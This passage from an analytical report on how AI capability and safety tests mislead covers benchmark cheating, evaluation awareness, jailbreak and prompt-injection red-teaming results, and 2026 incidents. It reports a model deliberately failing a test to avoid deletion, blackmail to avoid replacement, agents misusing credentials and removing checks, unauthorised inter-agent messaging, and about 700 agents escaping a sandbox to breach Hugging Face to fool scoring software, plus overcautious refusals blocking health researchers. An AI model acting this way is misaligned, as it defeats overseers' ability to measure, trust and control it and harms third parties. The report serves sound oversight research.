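AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% time horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, the horizon would take more than a year and a half to grow from 11.3 hours to 270, so the scoring choice changes the estimate by as much as that period of AI progress would.

Of the three figures, 11.3 hours seems the safest lower bound on the model's ability, because it counts only successes achieved within the rules. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every such run as a failure could make the estimate much too low. Some cheating is also relevant to the threat, because a criminal doesn't care whether a method is fair. A run is some evidence of the threat if the model exploited a real weakness that would also exist in a company's network, but very little if it copied the answer from the scoring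 software, which a company's network wouldn't have. METR's three totals don't separate these two kinds of cheating, so an overseer who wanted a single number would have to sort through the runs.

### Questions seen in training

Scores also come out too high when the test questions were in the training data. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

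The effect of memorized answers on a score is simple to calculate if you know how many the model has memorized, but outsiders rarely do. A model that can solve 60% of unfamiliar problems and has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test will score 68%. The error grows as more of the answers spread online, so a published benchmark tends to overstate the ability of newer models more than that of older ones.

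In SWE-bench Verified, this error combines with the faulty checks. A model that remembers the official repair will use the function name that the hidden check requires, so it passes problems that a programmer who hadn't seen the repair would fail. A score well above 84% could therefore reflect memory as much as skill. The two faults push the score in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the total how large each effect is.

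Secret or newly written tasks reduce the problem, although they cost far more. They also become less reliable once testers publish a solution, because the next generation of models may have been trained on it.

### Models that recognise a test

Faulty checks and remembered answers affect tests of what a model can do. Tests of propensity, which measure what a model tends to do, depend on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. It may not do so if it detects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). It may instead behave better than usual, or in whatever way the testers seem to want.

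Test environments contain many clues that models can use to recognise them. When AISI let an agent explore a sealed-off part of its research systems, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activity. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly recognised tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who counted only the disclosures would have thought that awareness was falling.

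Awareness can lower capability scores too. OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. According to O'Brien, o3 worked out the correct answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail. Nobody had told it to preserve itself, but the note gave it an unusually clear reason to fail.

According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. The models may also understand Anthropic's monitoring better than the researchers think, which would reduce confidence that they can't exploit gaps in it.

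Anthropic tries to make its tests more realistic, partly by starting them from records of its own staff's work with the models. OpenAI's experience suggests that this will help only for a while. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes OpenAI's finding that models can detect even a simulation built on real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. Newer models may recognise tests that earlier ones took to be real, so a better score on the same safety test could mean that a newer model is safer, or only that it is better at recognising the test.

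### Worse behaviour in the test than in real use

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models at OpenAI behaved in a test of whether an agent respects warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test. The gap was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports. Most people who worry about evaluation awareness expect the opposite, that models will behave better in tests.

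The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But many misjudged the test's purpose. Some took it for a test of resistance to prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Such a model may mistake a genuine warning for a trap and ignore it. Models that guessed the purpose correctly respected the warning 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that suspected a prompt injection test.

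The models' guesses about a test's purpose could be correlated with their behaviour for some other reason, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. The success rate rose substantially when they told it the right purpose and fell when they told it the wrong one. This is good evidence that beliefs about the purpose affect behaviour in the test. It is weaker evidence that they explain the whole gap between the test cases and the real ones, because the two were only approximately matched and the real warnings may have been easier to follow.

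An overseer can't correct for awareness just by assuming that models are worse than they look, because for these six models that would have moved the estimate further from the truth. A fixed correction in the other direction would be no better, because the gap for one model was more than three times the gap for another.

Tests can also overstate bad behaviour by leaving a model few good options. In an Anthropic experiment, models in a fictional company used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the team kept closing off alternatives until the harmful act became the best way to reach the goal, though the models could still have accepted replacement. The experiment can show that a model is capable of choosing blackmail, but anyone who takes the result as the rate of blackmail in ordinary use will be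 badly wrong. Another of the researchers has said that the team never presented the experiment as normal use.

### Fixed tests, monitoring and audits

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three ways to check whether models behave as their makers intend. The first is a set of fixed tests, which lets the company compare successive models and notice when an old problem returns. Fixed tests cover only problems someone has already thought of, and of the three methods they are the easiest for a model to recognise as a test.

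The second is to watch models during training and in use, starting with use inside the company. This shows real behaviour, including failures that would be hard to think up for a test. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, and the agent applied the instruction to security alerts as well and switched them off. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long tasks that staff had begun to use on a limited scale. The model failed in ways that pre-release tests had not caught, and the company paused access while it added monitoring and wrote new tests.

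If a company monitors 10,000 tasks and sees no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a day would fail seriously about 300 times a day. Even that bound assumes that the monitor caught every serious failure and that future tasks will resemble past ones.

OpenAI's third method is the adversarial audit, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for situations that make a model misbehave. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sealed environment to recover lost data, and inventing records without telling the user. An audit can uncover a rare failure that monitoring might take years to find. But RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* notes that audit results depend on the auditors'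 methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a failure happens in real use.

To estimate a threat, an overseer needs to know which kinds of failure can occur and how often they do, and each method supplies only part of this. An overseer could use audits to find a failure, check records of real use to see how common it is, and then add it to the fixed tests. This approach is weakest for serious failures that are too rare to appear in the records, because the overseer can't afford to wait for them to happen.

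### A trend that became steeper

Overseers also use past scores to predict future ones. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the November rate and 5.9 at the February rate. An organisation that had planned its defences around the November estimate would therefore have expected models to complete tasks less than half as long after a year as the February estimate implied.

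Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever earlier model was left out.

Fitting one steady rate to past data produces this kind of error whenever progress is accelerating, because the rate averages slow early growth with fast recent growth. Suppose the doubling time is eight months in the first year and four months in the second. There are four and a half doublings in two years, or one every 5.3 months on average. A forecaster who extends that average expects a 4.8-fold increase in the third year, but the increase is eightfold if the recent pace continues.

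Giving more weight to the most recent data would reduce the error, but a single unusual model could then distort the forecast. Cheating probably doesn't explain the acceleration, because AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often. The token cap, if anything, would have made the acceleration look smaller.

### A test that was supposed to last

The institute's latest result is from 1 December 2026. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the first attempt and in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)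 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The models had to obtain the stored password code of an administrator in the company's research division. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is 29 times the token cap AISI uses for its trend, so a test with the usual cap would probably have recorded a failure.

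Some features of the test made it too easy. A network configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. The simulated company also kept everything on its own premises, which few real companies do. But a larger budget, better software around the model or a human partner could have improved the results. AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling" in a statement quoted by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

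The result is "a floor" for what the models can do in a network like this one, but not for what an attacker would achieve against a company whose staff are watching for attacks. The configuration mistake may also explain part of AISI's surprise, if AISI's prediction assumed that models would start outside the network. It doesn't easily explain why the two Astra models always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

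The change from never to always probably exaggerates the difference between the models, though. If an attack has 20 steps and a model's success rate on each rises from 80% to 99%, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 1% to 82%. Tests by the security company Irregular show a large but less sudden improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the "Hard" problems in one set rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14% on the "Easy" problems, slightly lower than on the "Hard" ones. People evidently can't reliably judge how hard a problem will be for a model, which may be another reason why predictions like AISI's go wrong.

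### Whether the errors lean one way

Extrapolations of AI hacking ability have so far been too low. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress still exceeded them. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey had also underestimated scores on hacking exercises in 2025. However, a single acceleration in progress could have caused all these errors.

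Programming has stayed closer to its earlier trend than hacking has. AISI calculates that adding Mythos Preview to METR's results shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. Extending METR's trend would have given a nearly correct forecast, at least while METR had tasks long enough to measure the trend. The AI Digest forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The evidence supports correcting hacking forecasts more than it supports a rule that AI always beats the trend.

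Test scores themselves do not err consistently in one direction. Weak elicitation and short tasks make models look less capable, while cheating and remembered answers make them look more capable, and the balance differs from test to test. Evaluators can look for cheating in transcripts they already have, but they can detect weak elicitation only by rerunning the test with better methods. The errors that remain after reviewers have read the transcripts carefully are therefore more likely to be underestimates.

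Underestimating the pace also leaves overseers less time to prepare. Developers can restrict their own models, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best restricted ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the gap stays the same, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability could be released between January and April 2027.

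## Adversarial tests of safeguards

A model that could help a criminal may still be safe to release if its safeguards work. Developers and outside testers check the safeguards by attacking them as a criminal would, a practice called red-teaming. They usually imitate either someone who wants forbidden help from a model or someone who wants to take over an AI agent that works for somebody else.

The results also matter for the forecasts, because the biosecurity experts who thought that protective measures could bring the risk of an epidemic almost back to its starting level assumed that the models would resist jailbreaks.

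### Hours, success rates and dollars

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer harmful requests across a whole category. This time reflects the effort an attacker would need to discover a jailbreak, but not to reuse one. If someone finds a method in seven hours and shares it, the next person may need only minutes to use it. The time also depends on the searcher's skill and luck.

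Testers can also run the same collection of attacks on many models and report the share that succeed. The result depends on the collection, since a developer may have trained its model against older attacks. It also depends on the number of attempts. In a test of prompt injection, The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 a failure rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be almost 3%. Some situations are probably much easier to attack than others, so testers can't calculate one rate from the other and have to measure both. An average also doesn't show which attacks succeed. A rate of 2% could mean that every attack has a small chance of working, or that one attack in 50 always works.

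FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards. In July 2026 it ran 1,500 attacks, all based on publicly documented techniques, against each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding one cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that finding one on either model would cost more than $14,200.

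That conclusion is slightly too strong. If the average cost were only $4,700, about 5% of searches would still find nothing after $14,200 of spending. The figure also doesn't cover what someone with a new technique would have to spend. Even if the cost deters a curious teenager, it would hardly matter to a ransomware gang that expects to earn millions.

### What AISI found

According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had tested by that December, though the time they needed varied greatly. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

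| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | At least ten times as long |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

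In the first and best-known comparison, an expert broke the earlier model with a publicly known weakness but needed a new method for the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

The direction of the change is more certain than the factor of 40. AISI gives only one time for each model, and each time depends partly on luck. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, a single pair of times like these is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1 to more than 1,600. AISI also doesn't name the two models. If they came from different developers, some of the gap may reflect a lasting difference between the companies rather than progress. The need for a new method is probably better evidence of progress than the ratio is.

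The differences between developers and between kinds of request matter more for a threat estimate. The AI Security Institute attributes them mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and where it applies them. Some filters cover only one category of harmful request, such as biology, which leaves models much easier to misuse in the others. More capable models were not much harder to attack, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. An overseer therefore can't assume that a company's next model will be safer because it is more capable, or that safeguards that work well for biology will also work for hacking.

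In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The posts it listed between then and November contain no newer figure in expert hours, so the times from 2025 may now be too low or too high. Developers have had a year to strengthen their safeguards, but automation may have reduced the work an attacker must do. FAR.AI's results cover more recent models and show that the gap between companies was still wide in July 2026.

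### Competitions open to the public

A public competition brings in far more attackers than an institute can employ. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran the UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, which invited people to make AI agents break their rules. Contestants did not know which developer had made which model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a joint paper by AISI and Gray Swan, reports more than 60,000 successful attacks.

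The developers helped fund the contest. Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors* gives the prize pool as $170,000 after those two companies joined, and *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!* lists OpenAI as a co-sponsor. AISI and its American counterpart supported the contest and helped judge it, according to Gray Swan (2025).

The total of 60,000 is a poor measure of how weak the models were, because the contest rewarded people for the number of successes as well as for speed. A later contest, in November 2026, produced more useful figures. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 157,308 successes, or 2.8% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

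Only 1,179 of the entrants, about 26%, broke any model, and they averaged 133 successes each. The rest failed despite the prizes on offer. Some of them may have tried only briefly, and a real attacker might be more persistent.

### Between 2% and 94%

Gray Swan opened its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 to publish results that developers would otherwise keep private. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks. Some test safeguards against misuse, and others test a model's own tendencies, such as cheating on a task.

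The most widely reported range of results comes from prompt injection tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers took control of Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These attacks target the person or company using the agent, so the figures don't measure how easily a user could get help with a weapon. A model could do well on a prompt injection test and badly on a test of weapons misuse, or the reverse.

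Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 2.9% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if the attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance per attempt would give about a 36% chance of at least one success in 15 tries. The true figure would be lower if the same requests keep failing, and higher if attackers learn from each refusal. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

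Gray Swan (2026) says that it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps full control of the findings. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership did not obviously improve its ranking. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter is also on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*.

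### Developers' claims and later tests

Outside testers seldom repeat a developer's own test exactly, so most comparisons between claims and later findings are rough. Developers often report how a model responds to a single harmful message. The networking and security company Cisco tested 15 models with both single messages and whole conversations, and found that the choice of method could make a safeguard look several times stronger or weaker. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the success rates.

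| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Part of the increase comes from having more tries. Conversations averaged almost five messages. If each message to Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 3.6% chance of success, a conversation that long would succeed about 16% of the time, which accounts for that model's whole rise. For GPT-5.4 the same calculation gives only about 12%, less than the observed rate, so the conversation itself seems to have weakened the model's refusals. An overseer who read only the single-message results would have been far too optimistic about most of these models, though too pessimistic about Nova Micro.

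Cisco sells security products and recommends protection outside the model, so it has an interest in the result. It also tested the base models, while finished products may have filters that would stop some of these attacks.

In October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra to test, including one without the separate classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that this version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, whereas comparable versions of earlier models had refused them. With the full safeguards on, every version refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers.

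SecureBio had access that ordinary users lack, so it could test the product both with and without its classifiers. Testing only the finished product would have shown nothing wrong, even though most of its protection on these requests came from one layer, while testing only the version without classifiers would have made the product seem much weaker than it was. It is less certain that the fault was repaired than that it existed, because a model that refuses every request in a known test may still answer similar requests outside it.

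Outside results have also supported a developer's claim. Anthropic reported that, with extra safeguards on, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Space Lab. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Gray Swan's tracker, which used a different test and newer models, later ranked Anthropic's models close behind the two best at resisting prompt injection. That ranking makes Anthropic's claim more believable but does not confirm the result of zero.

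A claim about a model's safeguards can also become outdated after release. SecureBio reruns a set of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers to see whether their refusals change. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most results stayed flat between early October and early November. The clearest change was that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless questions to 57%. Its earlier safeguards had evidently blocked a lot of legitimate work. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that Claude's restrictions hindered American public health researchers during a hantavirus outbreak.

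### Whether protections are overrated

Many specialists think developers and governments put too much trust in safeguards. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that companies distribute dangerous biochemical capabilities with safeguards that can be "consistently circumvented". AISI's record supports this claim for skilled attackers, at least up to the end of 2025. FAR.AI's record doesn't support it for every model, because two of the four models withstood all 1,500 attacks.

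It is less clear whether the claim also holds for ordinary misusers. AISI's testers are professionals, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Skill also seemed to matter in FAR.AI's tests, where attacks that its experts designed produced about 12 times as many universal jailbreaks per attempt as an automated random search did on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, few of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study reported difficulty with safeguards, though some may never have had a request refused.

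A novice can get past a model's safeguards without an expert's skill if an expert publishes a method. The same method may work on several other companies' models. CAISI analysed a Gray Swan competition and found that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A test that stops at the first successful attack doesn't measure how widely the method spreads or how soon developers block it, though the threat from a published method depends on both.

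Some evidence comes from real users. Hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI improved ChatGPT's abilities, and experts judged some of the answers dangerously accurate, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Digital Trends describes. OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges, but only after ChatGPT had answered instead of refusing. The report doesn't establish how many of the users meant harm, or how many others had given up after a refusal.

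An overseer should expect skilled testers to disprove a developer's claim that nobody can break its safeguards. The tests so far neither confirm nor refute the weaker claim that safeguards stop most people who would misuse the model, because the testers are mostly people who are unusually good at attacking models. To test the weaker claim, researchers could give novices a fixed number of hours and access to all publicly available methods, and count how many succeed.

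Similar doubts apply to tests in which the adversary is the model itself and the safeguard is a monitor that watches its actions. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that the choice of simulated attacks can make these tests misleading.

### From hours to a probability of misuse

The protection gained when a model takes longer to break depends on how soon attackers give up. Suppose that an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, and needs 10 minutes on average to break one model and seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break another. An equally skilled attacker who stops after an hour would almost certainly break the first model but would have only a 13% chance of breaking the second. If the attacker continued for ten hours, the chance of breaking the second would rise to 76%.

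Sharing methods also increases the number of people who succeed. Suppose 200 people a year try to misuse the second model, each works 20 times more slowly than an expert, and each gives up after ten hours. About 14 of them would find a method on their own. If somebody also publishes a method that works for one month of the year, and everyone who tries in that month uses it, the number who succeed rises to about 29. Making methods ten times harder to find would reduce that total only to 18, because the published method would still work for a month. Also blocking published methods within two weeks would reduce it to about 10.

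Getting an answer from a model also doesn't mean someone can cause harm with it. AISI cautions that its measure of compliance does not capture whether an answer is correct or whether a novice could use it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources to do it. The number of attacks also depends on how many capable people try, so a model that takes seven hours to break may lead to more attacks than one that takes ten minutes, if more of them target it.

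Attackers can also choose a different model. If one company's model takes seven hours to break and a slightly less capable one takes ten minutes, the first model's safeguards hinder attackers only on tasks that the second can't do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", which is a fair description of models with similar abilities but goes too far if the least secure model is also much less capable.

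The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still useful because they delay misuse. Other developers can build a model of the same ability more cheaply each year, and some will release it without effective protection. Defenders can use the delay to prepare, but it may be short. According to outside data cited in the institute's report, open-weight models are only four to eight months behind closed ones overall.

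## Case reports: official risk classifications and incidents

Overseers must eventually turn test results into decisions, such as a rating for a model or an order to withdraw it. Some of these decisions are now old enough to compare with later events. The ratings mostly concern misuse by people, whereas in the incidents of 2026 the threat came from the model itself.

### Ratings given as a precaution

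In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had never used before. They are meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing the model. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy calls for the stricter level unless the company has established that a model is far enough below the threshold, as it had for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

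The safeguards included classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy out a file as large as a model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate questions. It also wanted to practise with the safeguards before it needed them, which is a reason to adopt them even if Opus 4 was harmless.

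Anthropic's only firm claim was that Opus 4 did not need the next level up. Later evidence could have disproved that claim, but not the company's admission that it did not know.

OpenAI gave its High rating as a similar precaution, in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026.

Later events support the cyber rating better than the biological one. In July 2026 a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in a real break-in, reproducing another agent's attack on a previously unknown flaw and running its own commands on a company's server. OpenAI had begun treating its models as a serious hacking risk about five months earlier. The closest thing to a test of the biological rating is the Active Site trial, which found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. This result makes the biological precautions of 2025 look early but doesn't show they were wrong, because the trial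 could not exclude a doubling of the success rate and OpenAI's threshold requires only "meaningful" help.

In early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that models of this class "may have cyber-critical capabilities". In September, the company rated Astra Critical.

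By then there was evidence from an incident as well as from tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and AI safety experts took the breach as a sign that the company's models had reached the critical level, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The breach alone doesn't meet OpenAI's definition, which requires a model to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. Hundreds of agents also worked together on the breach, so it is weaker evidence of what one agent can do. AISI's Zero Energy test in December also supports the rating, although no security staff defended the simulated network.

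In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with new ones. An attack with a new weapon that the model had helped to design would show that Anthropic was wrong about CB-2, but no event would show that it was wrong about CB-1 if the model in fact gives criminals little real help.

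### A warning about rogue agents

In spring 2026, METR made a different kind of estimate, treating the model itself as the adversary. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, read the models' reasoning, and asked the companies how they used and monitored them.

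METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

"Plausibly" is too vague to score for accuracy, but METR's report, published in May, did identify the right place to look. That month, OpenAI's agents began leaving one another messages that nobody at the company had authorised.

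### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everybody. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

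The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. HEAL Security reports that the letter relied partly on a rule about technology that foreign military intelligence might use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order at the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the concern. Most of what outsiders know about the grounds for the order therefore comes from Anthropic, which objected to them.

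Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic gave the same work to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are right, the uplift from the technique was close to zero, since a criminal could have got the same help elsewhere. The Record quotes the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who denied that the technique was a bypass at all, arguing that defenders find and fix flaws every day.

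A better argument for the order than the demonstration is that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards might therefore let people reach hacking abilities that GPT-5.5 doesn't have, while the same gap in a weaker model would expose much less. On this view, the government was right to worry about Fable 5 in particular, even though every other model passed the same demonstration.

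Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak can get into this margin without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic replied that Amazon's technique did only that. Testers had also spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. This is a reasonable answer to the report, but it doesn't show that nobody could extend the technique, and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling the technique minor.

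On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both versions. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing.

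The controls may have ended because the technique no longer worked, because officials had come to see it as minor, or because Anthropic had agreed to cooperate more closely. The Commerce Secretary's letter of 26 June mentioned progress in the talks and the company's commitment to work on testing standards, which fits the last explanation best. The best evidence for a false alarm comes from CAISI, part of the department that issued the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

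Anthropic has since proposed that companies and governments judge a jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first question and probably on the second. It might score high on the other two, because Anthropic describes it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Adding up the four scores could therefore rate a jailbreak as fairly serious even if it gives attackers little or nothing new, so the first question has to count for more than the others.

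An overseer could have asked the first question before issuing the order. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had already found that other public models could discover the same flaws.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task an agent has to exploit a given flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the agents could download software packages through Artifactory, a server OpenAI ran for that purpose.

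Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later investigated what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used Artifactory as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, using login details that people had accidentally left on the public internet and then several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

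The agents broke into Hugging Face mostly to learn enough about the scoring software to fool it. They had already worked out how to obtain the answers, but they believed that the software would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

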